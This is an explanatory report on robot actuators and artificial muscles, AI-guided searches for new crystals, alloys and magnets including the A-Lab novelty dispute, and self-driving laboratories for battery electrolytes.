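A roller screw turns rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers travel along a threaded shaft and spread the load over many contact lines, so the screw can withstand heavy shocks. If each turn advances the screw 5 mm and it pushes 5 cm from the knee's axis, the effective gear ratio is about 63:1. With the 2 Nm motor, the screw would push with about 2,500 newtons and give the knee 126 Nm, before friction. Some humanoids have roller screws in their legs because the long, thin shape fits well there and the loads are high.

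Robots use different gear ratios in different joints. *RAIPAL* has 22:1 gears in the upper arm, which carries the most weight, and 7.33:1 gears in the forearm, which has to move quickly. With the same rotor, the upper-arm gears would make the rotor's inertia at the joint nine times as large as the forearm gears would. The term "quasi-direct drive" is used loosely for both the 36:1 exoskeleton and the 72:1 actuator in X2-N, though *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* reserves it for ratios below 10:1.

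A low gear ratio does not guarantee a lighter or cooler joint. *AGILOped* compares two actuators that both peak at about 40 Nm. The one with 7:1 gears weighs 1.1 kg, twice as much as the one with 36:1 gears, whose smaller motor turns faster and runs more efficiently. In an idealised comparison, the gear ratio doesn't affect the inertia at the joint. A rotor with twice the radius and the same mass has four times the inertia, but it gives twice the torque, so it needs only half the ratio, which cuts the N² factor to a quarter. In that case, the advantage of low ratios comes from lighter gears with less friction. Software that optimises a motor and its gears together still has to work within these trade-offs.

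### How artificial muscles work

*Assessment of the Suitability of Selected Linear Actuators* defines an artificial muscle as a single component that reversibly contracts, expands or rotates in response to a stimulus. Researchers compare muscles by stress (force divided by cross-sectional area) and strain (change in length divided by resting length). Human muscle has a peak stress of about 0.35 megapascals (MPa) and can sustain about 0.1 MPa, according to *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?*.

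The oldest type of artificial muscle in common use is the pneumatic McKibben muscle, a rubber tube inside a braided sleeve. Compressed air makes the tube bulge, and because the fibres of the braid can't stretch, the tube gets shorter. It stops shortening when the fibres lie at about 55 degrees to its length. A muscle whose braid starts at 25 degrees can therefore shorten by at most 36 percent. *Low-voltage electrohydraulic actuators for untethered robotics* lists strains of 40 to 300 percent for McKibben muscles, but nothing can shorten by more than 100 percent, so the 300 percent figure can't describe a contraction.

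A shape-memory alloy, usually nickel and titanium, switches between two crystal structures. A stretched wire shortens back to its original length when a current heats it, and can be stretched again when it cools. The wire is very strong for its size. One alloy that Li, Dang and colleagues reported in *Generative Inversion for Property-Targeted Materials Design* (2025) delivered 9.9 joules per cubic centimetre, or about 1,100 joules per kilogram, while muscle delivers at most 40 joules per kilogram. But the crystal change alone absorbed 43 joules per gram, so less than 3 percent of the heat became work. The time the wire takes to cool also limits how often it can contract.

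A dielectric elastomer actuator is a thin rubber film between two stretchable electrodes. Opposite charges on the electrodes attract and squeeze the film, which becomes thinner and spreads sideways. The squeezing stress is the rubber's permittivity times the square of the electric field. For silicone at 40 volts per micrometre, the stress is only about 0.04 MPa, so designers work close to the field at which the rubber breaks down. A film 50 micrometres thick needs 2,000 volts to reach 40 volts per micrometre, while a film 5 micrometres thick needs only 200. But for the same total thickness, the thinner film requires ten times as many layers, all free of defects.

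HASEL (hydraulically amplified self-healing electrostatic) actuators are pouches of insulating oil with electrodes on the outside. A voltage pulls the electrodes together and pushes the oil into the rest of the pouch, which bulges and shortens. The oil can restore the insulation after a spark, but in many designs a spark can puncture the pouch's plastic film. *HASEL Artificial Muscles for a New Generation of Lifelike Robots* (Rothemund, Kellaris and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements on several kinds of HASEL actuator.

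Twisted and coiled muscles are made by twisting a fibre, such as nylon thread, until it coils like a spring. Heat makes the fibre swell sideways and untwist, which pulls the coils together. *Emerging innovations in electrically powered artificial muscle fibers* describes a version that combines stiff aramid fibres with silver-plated nylon to carry high loads at a lower temperature. Like shape-memory wire, these fibres have to lose their heat before they can contract again. Other fibres are made of liquid crystal elastomers, rubbers whose aligned molecules lose their order when heated. Benecke, Aibibu and Cherif (2026), in *Cytocompatible liquid crystal elastomer fibers*, measured 31.2 joules per kilogram and an average of 46 watts per kilogram in such a fibre, close to human muscle. The fastest contraction took 0.47 seconds, not including the time to relax.

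### Muscles and motors compared

| Actuator | Stress (MPa) | Strain (%) | Speed | Efficiency (%) | Life (cycles) | Drive voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human muscle | 0.1 sustained, 0.35 peak | 20–40 | 500% of length per second | 40 | 10⁹, with regrowth | about 0.1 V |
| Geared motor | 0.02–0.05 between rotor and coils | No limit | 65–130 rpm at the joint | 60–85 moving, 0 holding | over 10⁷ | 24–48 V |
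| Pneumatic (McKibben) | about 2.5 at 3 bar | up to 36 | Depends on valves | 10–20 with compressor | 10⁵–10⁷ | 24 V for valves |
| Shape-memory wire | 100–300 | 3–5 | About 1 contraction per second or slower | under 3 | 10³–10⁶ | a few volts |
| Dielectric elastomer stack | 0.04 at 40 V/µm | 5.5 | up to 50 cycles per second | Not measured | over 36,000 | 200 V to several kV |
| HASEL (Peano type) | 0.21 | 15 | 6,100% of length per second | about 20 in other types | 10⁴–10⁵ | 8–10 kV |
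| Coiled polymer fibre | 10–20 | 10–20 | About 1 contraction per second or slower | about 1 | 10⁶ | a few volts to tens of volts |

The HASEL row contains measurements from Rothemund and colleagues, except for the voltage, which is from *A Review of Electrically Driven Soft Actuators for Soft Robotics*. The dielectric elastomer row mostly describes one stack tested in 2026, and its stress is a calculated value. The motor's speeds are those of X2-N. Most other figures for motors, pneumatic muscles, wires and coiled fibres are rounded typical values. The pneumatic stress is the ideal value at the start of a contraction.

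An electric motor produces less stress than muscle, but its rotor can keep turning at high speed, and a gear reducer converts that speed into force. Motors also run at the voltage of an ordinary battery pack and last for years. A HASEL artificial muscle with a life of 100,000 cycles would wear out in about 28 hours at one contraction per second.

Summaries of artificial muscles often combine the best figures from different designs, which can make them sound closer to human muscle than they are. HASEL actuators, for example, have reached a stress of 0.3 MPa, an efficiency of 21 percent and a lifetime of more than a million cycles, but not all in the same design. The design that survived a million cycles produced only 0.002 MPa, less than 1 percent of muscle's peak. The 0.3 MPa came from another design driven at resonance, the frequency at which it moves the most.

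Record figures for force or power per kilogram also tend to include only the muscle's weight. A stack of six HASEL actuators weighing 30 g can lift 500 g, but the 30 g excludes the 8,000-volt supply. Pneumatic muscles need a compressor or a tank, plus valves for each independently controlled muscle, and losses in the tubing slow them down. By contrast, the half-kilogram weight of the actuator in *AGILOped* includes its motor controller and position sensor.

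*A Robotic Testing Platform for Pipelined Discovery of Resilient Soft Actuators* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports all the weights for a walking robot with dielectric elastomer muscles. Its 12 muscles weigh 28 g in total, and the whole robot weighs 183 g. Connected to a bench power supply, the robot can carry more than 200 g, over seven times the weight of its muscles, and its top speed is 22 cm per minute. The portable electronics weigh 167 g and were too weak to make the robot walk. Adding them to the muscles would make the drive system seven times as heavy.

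Researchers are trying to lower the voltage that dielectric elastomer actuators need. Peng, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Low-voltage and high-output dielectric elastomer actuators for untethered soft machines*, describe actuators that run on 200 volts. The lower voltage should allow smaller power electronics, which may help mobile robots more than another record for actuator stress would.

### Where muscles could replace motors

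Artificial muscles are most likely to succeed in hands, faces and other places with many small joints. Halving every dimension of a motor cuts its continuous torque per kilogram by about 30 percent, because it has less current-carrying copper relative to its cooling surface. Small gears are also harder to make precisely. The designers of the robot AthenaZero put its finger motors in the torso and ran cables down the arms. An artificial muscle fibre pulls in a straight line, needs no gears and can lie next to many others in a forearm.

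*Electrofluidic fiber muscles* (Afsar, 2026) presents electrically driven, fluid-filled fibres as artificial muscles. MIT's *A new type of electrically driven artificial muscle fiber* explains that servo motors are hard to pack densely and concentrate weight near the joints. Raising the fluid's starting pressure makes the fibres respond faster but reduces how far they can contract.

Several other teams have built working limbs and small robots. Northwestern Engineering (2025) describes a human-sized leg with plastic bones, elastic tendons and three artificial muscles that bend the knee and ankle. *Scientists created artificial, life-like muscles for humanoid robots* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports on muscles that play a piano and move robotic eyes. These are probably the fibres described in *Penn Engineering Develops Artificial Muscles for Precise Robot Control* (Newsroom America, 2026), which combine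 a liquid crystal elastomer with graphene and a copper coil. A member of the Penn team said the next challenge was to combine more of them into one system. *Finger-controlled robotic beetle sports artificial muscles and two-way feedback* (Holovnova, 2026) describes a small robot from the Korean university KAIST with 3D-printed muscles made of the same type of material. Artificial muscles can therefore move a limb or a small machine, but this is still far from a humanoid that can work a full shift.

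Soft muscles also give way in a collision, and electrostatic ones make little noise because they have no gears. Electrostatic muscles need almost no power to hold a position, since they only have to keep their charge. Popular Science's *Oil-filled ‘muscles’ give this robot leg a spring in its step* reports that a HASEL leg needed 1.2 percent as much energy as a leg with an ordinary motor. A muscle that is about 20 percent efficient could not be 80 times as efficient as a good motor at lifting or walking, so the saving almost certainly comes from holding still. That could still be valuable for a robot that stands with its knees bent for much of the day. The leg hops on a fixed circular track, and battery power and free walking are still future work, according to The Robot Report.

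### AI searches for better actuator materials

Fatigue is a major weakness of shape-memory alloys. They change structure at a higher temperature when heated than when cooled, and this gap, called thermal hysteresis, is associated with damage in every cycle. After 60 cycles, the transformation temperature of ordinary nickel-titanium shifts by 25 °C. In *Accelerated search for materials with targeted properties by adaptive design*, Xue, Balachandran and colleagues (2016) looked for alloys with a smaller gap by replacing some of the nickel with copper, iron and palladium, which gave 797,504 possible compositions.

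The team made and measured 22 alloys, then trained a model to predict the gap and the uncertainty of each prediction. The program picked four new alloys at a time, balancing those with the smallest predicted gaps against those whose measurements would most improve the model. The team retrained the model with the new measurements after each round. Nine rounds produced 36 alloys, 14 of which had a smaller gap than any of the original 22. The smallest gap fell from 3.15 °C in the original set to 1.84 °C in the sixth round.

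The winning alloy is less useful for a muscle than that figure suggests, because it changes into a structure called the R phase, which typically gives a strain of only about 1 percent. Among alloys that change into another structure with a larger strain, the best gap was 9.1 °C, compared with 16 °C for a known alloy. Other researchers had described that known alloy as having almost no hysteresis because they had measured its electrical resistance instead of its heat flow. The experiment shows that a model can find better alloys from very little data, but not how much time the model saved, since no team of metallurgists searched the same recipes without it.

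Li, Dang and colleagues instead looked for alloys that work above 300 °C, for aircraft and nuclear plants. They trained a generative network on 750 data points to propose both an alloy's composition and its heat treatment. A second network predicted the alloy's properties, with a typical error of 44 °C in the transformation temperature and 2.1 joules per cubic centimetre in the work output. The program adjusted its proposals until the predicted values reached 400 °C and 10 joules per cubic centimetre, which left 97 candidates.

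The researchers excluded alloys with expensive palladium and made five of the rest. The best reached 404 °C and a work output of 9.9 joules per cubic centimetre, almost exactly on target, with a hysteresis of 29 °C. Two others matched its work output at 360 and 374 °C. That is a strong result for five samples, but a muscle that must be heated above 400 °C is unsuitable for a household robot's hand. The tests also did not measure how many cycles the alloys survive. *Noise‐Aware Active Learning to Develop High‐Temperature Shape Memory Alloys* likewise found alloys that absorb more heat as they change structure. This is useful for storing heat, but an actuator would need more heat supplied and removed in every cycle.

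Dielectric elastomer muscles fail quickly at the high electric fields where they are strongest, which is a problem for robots. To address this, Li, Yin and colleagues built a machine that drives two muscles at once and measures their force, movement and electrical properties. They defined lifetime as the time until the movement fell to 80 percent of its initial value. They tested four field strengths and four frequencies, then compared three conductive pastes for the wire connection and five concentrations of carbon nanotubes in the electrodes.

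The main improvement came from the paste, a part researchers had mostly overlooked. Replacing a mixture of silicone and carbon black with carbon grease raised the average lifetime at one cycle per second by 22 percent. At 50 cycles per second, carbon grease and a higher nanotube concentration together raised it by 99 percent. Larger muscles made with the improved materials ran for ten hours at one cycle per second with little loss of force or movement.

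The paper presents this as a first step toward a self-driving laboratory for actuators, but the researchers planned the comparisons themselves and changed one factor at a time. Researchers have also applied machine learning to other parts of these devices. *Stimuli-Responsive Smart Polymer* mentions neural networks that design electrode patterns, which researchers then checked by experiment. Choosing muscles to test more cleverly would speed up research on lifetime only to a limited extent, because making and testing them is slow. The team made the muscles by hand, 16 at a time, in about eight hours. Testing a batch on two channels, for up to three hours per muscle, could take another 24 hours. With 16 channels, the tests would take up to three hours, and making the muscles would become the slowest step.

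## Predicting new materials by computer and making them

The searches for shape-memory alloys adjusted the recipe of a known material. Computers can also predict crystals that nobody has made, and now predict millions of them. Checking one prediction in a laboratory still takes days, so the value of a search depends on how many of its crystals can be made and how many of those are useful.

### The steps from prediction to powder

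A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction, and its smallest repeating block is the unit cell. A program can propose a new crystal by swapping different elements into a known one, or by placing atoms at random and then shifting them to lower their energy. It can also use a generative model trained on known crystals to produce new ones.

The program then estimates whether the crystal would be stable. The standard method, density functional theory (DFT), calculates a crystal's energy from quantum mechanics. It uses the overall density of the electrons instead of following each one, which makes the calculation feasible but requires an approximation for how electrons affect each other. Researchers compare the result with the energies of all other known arrangements of the same atoms, including mixtures of compounds. The lowest energies across all compositions form a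 boundary called the convex hull. A crystal on the hull counts as stable, while one above it could lower its energy by changing into something else, although it may never do so. For example, diamond lies above the hull because graphite has slightly less energy.

DFT is too slow to check tens of millions of candidates, so most searches first screen them with a neural network trained on earlier DFT results. The network is thousands of times faster but adds its own error, typically 10 to 30 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom. Many predicted crystals are stable by a margin smaller than this error.

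Next, the program filters the stable crystals for a property, such as how easily lithium moves through them. Chemists then choose which powders to mix, how hot to bake them and for how long. *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023) notes that there is no clear procedure for making a new solid, and presents an algorithm that uses failed attempts to pick the next starting powders. Finally, the chemists point X-rays at the product. Regularly spaced atoms scatter the rays at particular angles, and the resulting pattern of peaks can be used to identify the material. In Rietveld refinement, a program adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one.

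In these databases, "stable" describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero, but chemists make most crystals in furnaces, where heat favours disorder. If two elements share half of a crystal's sites at random and in equal numbers, the randomness lowers the crystal's free energy by about 38 meV per atom at 1,000 °C. The ordered version is more stable at that temperature only if its energy is lower by more than that. About half of the entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals contain some disorder of this kind, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). Real crystals also have defects, such as missing atoms and impurities, which can determine how well they conduct ions or resist cracking. The hull doesn't reflect what the elements cost, or whether a factory could turn the material into a wire, a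 thin film or a magnet.

### Three large searches

Google DeepMind's GNoME is the largest of these searches. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started with about 69,000 materials from a public database, the Materials Project. They used neural networks to pick promising candidates, calculated the candidates' energies with DFT, and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, the share of picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6 percent to over 80 percent. The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with everything in the earlier databases. Many of these were unstable compared with other new crystals, which left 381,000 on the updated hull.

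Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's stable crystals. This is good evidence that many of the predictions are realistic, but it does not give a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. 404 Media (2024) reports a critique by the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who examined a random sample and found no crystal that was at once credible, novel and useful. Most were simple variations on known compounds. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, said an entry for H₂O₁₁ was plainly wrong. DeepMind stood by its paper, and Cheetham and Seshadri considered the method sound. Their complaint about usefulness matters most to engineers, who need a crystal with a particular property and do not have time to go through hundreds of thousands. GNoME's filter for lithium conductors left 528 candidates, which are still predictions.

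Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set out to find a solid electrolyte for batteries. In *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe swapping 54 elements into known crystals to produce 32.6 million candidates. A neural network predicted that 589,609 were stable. Only 8,795 of these had enough lithium and a wide band gap, which stops electrons from leaking through the electrolyte. Of those, 583 could withstand the voltages in a battery. Simulations of moving lithium ions reduced the number to 147, and filters for cost, softness and low density left 23, including 18 new compositions. The whole process took under 80 hours on about a thousand virtual machines.

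The laboratory results were much weaker. The team tried to make four compounds, but three attempts produced a known form of lithium yttrium chloride. The fourth produced Na₂LiYCl₆, which matched the predicted structure. Its simulated conductivity was 0.12 millisiemens per centimetre at room temperature, but the team measured only 0.0022 at 100 °C, where ions move far more easily. Extrapolating that measurement to room temperature gives a value several thousand times lower than the prediction. Solid electrolytes generally need about 1 millisiemens per centimetre, so this one is far from useful.

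The filters were also questionable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most known solid electrolytes would have failed them, and that their models covered only ordered crystals, although fast lithium conductors are very often disordered. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) adds that the search did not use the laboratory results to improve the models. The 80 hours therefore cover only the time taken to shorten a list of candidates, which did not yield a good electrolyte.

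Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures directly instead of filtering a list of candidates. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained it on 607,683 structures and then adjusted it to generate crystals with chosen properties. For a laboratory test, they set four target values for bulk modulus (resistance to compression) and generated 8,192 structures for each. Filters for novelty, stability and oxygen content left 75. Experts chose four of these, and chemists managed to make one, a tantalum chromium oxide (TaCr₂O₆).

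The target for that crystal was 200 gigapascals. Four measurements gave an average of 158 and a maximum of 169. Zeni and colleagues describe the result as within 20 percent of the target, which is true of the maximum, but the average was 21 percent below. The product was also a disordered version of the predicted crystal, and Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists first made this disordered version in 1971.

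| Search | Crystals proposed | Left after filters | Tried by the team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | over 1 billion | 381,000 stable, 528 possible lithium conductors | None | Others had independently made 736 |
| Microsoft and Pacific Northwest | 32.6 million | 23 | 4 | 1 predicted structure, with very low conductivity |
| MatterGen | 32,768 | 75 | 4 | 1, disordered and already known |

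### How often predicted crystals form

To test the databases, Di Gianluca and colleagues tried in 2026 to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one large database listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together with an electric arc. Eight samples formed ordered crystals at the intended composition, ten formed disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and most of the rest separated into several substances. Three of the eight ordered compounds were already in the literature, and by the strictest standard only three were new. The three new compounds are each more than 60 percent platinum by weight, so they are unlikely to be used in robots.

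Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one of the databases, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

Simple extra filters might prevent many of the failed attempts. Eleven of the compounds were below the hull in one database, had a low predicted chance of disorder, and had no vibrations that would make the structure collapse. Eight of these formed, and none of the other 23 did. With these filters, the team would have needed about 1.4 attempts per success instead of more than four. But the researchers chose this combination after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new compounds. Some of the compounds that didn't form by arc melting might form by a slower method.

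Success depends heavily on which compounds researchers choose. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier search within one well-understood chemical family, in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, and another for sulfides and selenides, in which none of 15 did. *From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, reports that researchers across the field have predicted millions of structures but made only several hundred.

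AI agents have taken over more of the computer work. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a group of agents that run a complex simulation method from start to finish, which should allow many more scientists to use it. Di Gianluca and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to write analysis code, fit X-ray patterns and search the literature. Agents like these can save weeks of setting up calculations and reading papers. However, they do not make the approximations in a simulation more accurate, and samples that needed annealing in the 2026 test still spent a week in a furnace.

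### The A-Lab dispute

Robots could help close the gap between predicting materials and making them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Software chose recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and baked the powders. Another program interpreted the products' X-ray patterns and changed the recipe if the synthesis had failed.

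Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the patterns and concluded that none of the materials was new. They looked closely at 36 products that the A-Lab paper classed as successes, which meant that the target made up more than half of the sample. They found at least one of these problems in 35 of them:

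- In 18 cases, the model fitted the X-ray pattern very badly, often missing strong peaks.
- In 8 cases, the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 24 cases, there was no evidence that the elements were ordered as predicted, and a disordered version was already known.
- In 3 cases, the identification was correct but other chemists had already reported the compound.

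In the predicted crystal of the magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel have fixed places, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak, and the atoms are spaced as they would be in an ordinary blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. In other cases, X-rays can't show whether the elements have fixed places. They scatter off electrons, so elements with similar numbers of electrons, such as tin and antimony, look almost identical. Five of the products belonged to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

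The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) later explained in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic" instead of "novel" materials. The team also re-analysed the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because it had been in the training data. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates the correction to 2026 and gives the revised total as 36 of 57 targets.

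That total includes partly disordered versions of the targets, as Di Gianluca and colleagues note, so it does not answer the objection about novelty. The claim that the robot laboratory discovered dozens of materials in 17 days was wrong, but making something close to its target 63 percent of the time is still an achievement in automation.

By 2026, the A-Lab was working through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*. The figure measures how fast the laboratory gets from one experiment to the next, and the article gives no baseline, such as how many furnaces the human has. A powder that must bake for five hours takes five hours for a robot too. Running day and night instead of 40 hours a week gives a factor of about four. The remaining factor of about 24 has to come from handling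 many samples at once and cutting the idle time between steps, and a chemist with more furnaces could achieve some of that.

The figure also does not measure how many identifications were correct or how many of the materials are useful. If people have to check every X-ray pattern, as they did for the correction, checking soon becomes the slowest step. Better software may help. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that compares several explanations of a pattern, which is close to what Leeman and colleagues asked for.

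### Magnets with little or no rare earth

The search most relevant to robot motors is for permanent magnets that need fewer rare-earth metals. Neodymium is one of these metals, and magnets for motors that run hot often also contain dysprosium or terbium, which are scarcer "heavy" rare earths. For more than 20 years, researchers have looked for alternatives without rare earths, largely by trial and error, according to Ames National Laboratory's *Ames Lab scientist provides AI-driven roadmap for future permanent magnet design*.

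A motor magnet needs high magnetisation, which determines the strength of its field. It also needs high coercivity, the ability to withstand an opposing field such as the one from the motor's coils. Coercivity requires anisotropy, which means the magnetisation lies much more easily along one direction in the crystal than along others. The magnet must also operate far below its Curie temperature, at which it loses its magnetism.

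Magnetisation is the easiest of these to calculate, and generative searches have concentrated on it. Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate crystals with a magnetisation equivalent to about 2.3 tesla, made from elements with low supply risk and with almost no cobalt or gadolinium. But iron is cheap and reaches about 2.2 tesla, yet it makes a poor permanent magnet because its magnetisation changes direction too easily. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge that a practical magnet would also need high coercivity and a suitable Curie temperature. They did not make any of the magnet candidates.

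*DiffCrysGen* (2025) describes another generative model and narrows 237,011 crystals without rare earths to 2,488 magnet candidates. It counts a crystal as stable if it has less energy than its separate elements. This is a much weaker test than the convex hull, because a crystal that passes may still break down into other compounds.

*Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy* (2025) reports a search among compounds of iron, cobalt and zirconium that did calculate anisotropy. It found 9 stable compounds and 81 nearly stable ones. Changing the proportions of the elements in one of them raised its predicted anisotropy to 1.1 megajoules per cubic metre, compared with 4 to 5 for the main compound in neodymium magnets. Even if chemists can make the new compound, it would probably compete with cheaper and weaker magnets.

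MatterGen is poorly suited to finding a replacement for neodymium magnets. *Diffusion–Model–Driven Discovery of Ferroelectrics for Photocurrent Applications* reports that it becomes unreliable for unit cells of more than 20 atoms, and that models of this type do badly on compounds rich in rare earths. The main compound in neodymium magnets, Nd₂Fe₁₄B, has 68 atoms in its unit cell, so MatterGen would have been unlikely to discover it. More data is becoming available, however. *High-throughput Discovery of Magnetic Rare Earth Transition Metal Alloys* (2026) mentions a 67,573-entry database of magnetic measurements, which researchers extracted from published work using language models.

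Few AI-proposed magnets have been measured. Ames National Laboratory's *Researchers use AI to find new magnetic materials without critical elements* describes a team that made alloys of cerium, zirconium and iron and found that its model had successfully predicted their Curie temperatures. Cerium is a rare earth, but an abundant one. The result supports the model's predictions only for Curie temperature, and the alloys would still need high coercivity to be useful in a motor.

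Coercivity is hard to predict because it depends on how a factory makes the magnet, especially on the size of its grains and what lies between them. Neodymium magnets typically reach only about a quarter of the coercivity their crystals allow in theory. A project called AIM-MAG, led by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute with Ames National Laboratory as a partner, will use AI to guide the manufacture of strong magnets without heavy rare earths. This work may well help robot makers sooner than the search for new crystals, because factories already know how to make neodymium magnets and motor designers trust them.

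### Whether materials science has enough data

People who hope for much faster discovery often point to the success of AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures that biologists had collected in a public database over five decades. In *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, Smit and Garcia (2026) argue that the same approach won't work for materials because there is too little data and synthesis is too complex. They think AI has to be combined with chemical insight.

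A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, but a material's formula does not determine its structure. Diamond and graphite, for example, are both carbon. A material's behavior also depends on how it was heated, cooled and shaped, so a useful record has to include the whole process. The largest databases contain mostly calculations for perfect crystals. Chemists seldom publish failed syntheses, so models have few examples of what does not work. Prashant Singh, who wrote the Ames roadmap, says that a model trained only on data makes predictions only within the range of that data, and he recommends building physics into the model.

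Merchant and colleagues are more optimistic. They point out that researchers can keep generating data on materials, unlike text or images, and that GNoME's errors fell steadily as its dataset grew. But their data came from DFT, so more of it would make a model better at imitating DFT, and the model would still miss what DFT calculations of perfect crystals leave out.

Automated experiments could supply the data on synthesis that the calculations lack. According to Scientific American, the A-Lab is installing a furnace that monitors reactions as they happen, because researchers usually know only what went in and what came out. The laboratory hopes to build a dataset from which a model could learn to predict syntheses.

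The necessary scale is large but not absurd. The A-Lab attempted 57 materials in 17 days, or about 1,200 a year. At that rate, one laboratory would need about 140 years to attempt as many materials as AlphaFold had protein structures to train on, and a hundred laboratories would need less than two years. That estimate covers only making a powder and identifying it. Measuring how a material fatigues or ages could add months per sample, and results from many laboratories can be combined only if they use the same procedures and keep their instruments calibrated.

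The shortage of data is a much bigger problem for a general model for designing any material than for a search with a narrow goal. Xue's team needed only 22 measured alloys to start finding shape-memory alloys with less hysteresis. Most improvements to a robot's parts have a narrow goal, such as a better version of a particular magnet, alloy or electrolyte, so a few hundred well-chosen experiments may be enough.

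## Self-driving laboratories for battery electrolytes and electrodes

Liquids are easier to automate than the powders in the A-Lab, because a pump can mix a new recipe in minutes and nothing has to be baked. Robots can now mix and measure more than a hundred electrolytes in half a day. But a laboratory still has to charge and discharge a battery for days or months to learn how long it lasts with a new electrolyte, and this testing takes up nearly all the time in each round of experiments.

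### One round of the loop

A liquid electrolyte is usually a lithium salt dissolved in two or three solvents, often with a few percent of additives. At the start of a round, a program sends the robot a list of recipes. The robot draws the ingredients from stock bottles and mixes them, normally inside a sealed chamber filled with argon, because moisture spoils most lithium electrolytes.

In the quickest loops, the robot then measures how well the liquid conducts ions, rinses its electrodes and goes on to the next recipe. Other laboratories build a coin cell, a button-shaped test battery about 2 cm across. A robot arm stacks the electrodes and separator in a metal can, adds a few drops of electrolyte, and moves the can to a press that seals it. A circuit called a test channel then charges and discharges the cell repeatedly. The program adds the results to its model and chooses the next recipes.

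*ALBATROSS* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for a robot of this kind at the Korean university KAIST. The robot takes about 4 minutes to mix an electrolyte, build a cell and start the test, so a batch of 48 cells takes about 200 minutes. Cycling the cells then takes about six days, or 98 percent of the total time, so even an infinitely fast robot would shorten the process by only 2 percent. Six days is enough time for two slow initial cycles and about 50 faster ones. At the faster rate, 1,000 cycles would take 12 weeks.

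The arm could build more than 2,000 cells in six days, but ALBATROSS has 48 channels, which limits it to about 240 cells a month. More channels would let the laboratory test more electrolytes in each round, but a program that learns from the results would still have to wait just as long for them. So far, the team has tested the robot with a standard electrolyte and has not used the robot for a search.

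### How a program chooses the next mixture

Most of these laboratories use Bayesian optimisation. As in the search for shape-memory alloys by Xue's team, a model predicts a value for each untested mixture, with an uncertainty that is small near mixtures the robot has already measured and larger elsewhere. The program combines the two numbers into a score and picks the highest-scoring mixture.

One common score is the expected improvement, the average amount by which a mixture would beat the current record if failures count as zero. For a predicted mean μ, an uncertainty σ and a record r, it is

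EI = (μ − r) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − r) / σ

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose that the best mixture so far conducts 12.0 millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm), and that three others are available:

| Mixture | Predicted conductivity (mS/cm) | Uncertainty | Chance of a record | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1 | 0.1 | 84% | 0.11 |
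| B | 11.5 | 0.8 | 27% | 0.13 |
| C, similar to B | 11.4 | 0.8 | 23% | 0.10 |

Mixture A would probably beat the record, but only slightly. The program tests mixture B instead because it could beat the record by much more, even though it will probably fail.

If B conducts only 11.0 mS/cm, 0.5 less than predicted, the model also lowers its prediction for C. The correlation between the two is 0.9, so C's prediction falls by 0.9 × 0.5 to 10.95 mS/cm, and its uncertainty is multiplied by √(1 − 0.9²), which reduces it to 0.35. C now has almost no chance of a record, so the robot can save an experiment by skipping it and testing A next.

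The saving depends on similar recipes giving similar results. They do for conductivity, but changing one ingredient can make a cell fail much sooner. In *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a neural network to learn from the data which recipes behave alike. On an artificial test function with many sharp peaks, the network's squared error was 42 percent lower than a standard model's.

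### Searches that test only the liquid

Carnegie Mellon University built one of the early systems. *Autonomous discovery of battery electrolytes with robotic experimentation and machine-learning* (2020) describes 40 hours of continuous experiments on water-based electrolytes. The university's next robot, Clio, worked with the kind of electrolyte used in ordinary lithium-ion cells. In *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation* (2022), Dave, Mitchell and colleagues gave it three solvents and one salt, with more than 1,000 possible combinations of proportions. In 42 tests over two working days, Clio found a mixture that was 30 to 40 percent more conductive than one the team had chosen in advance.

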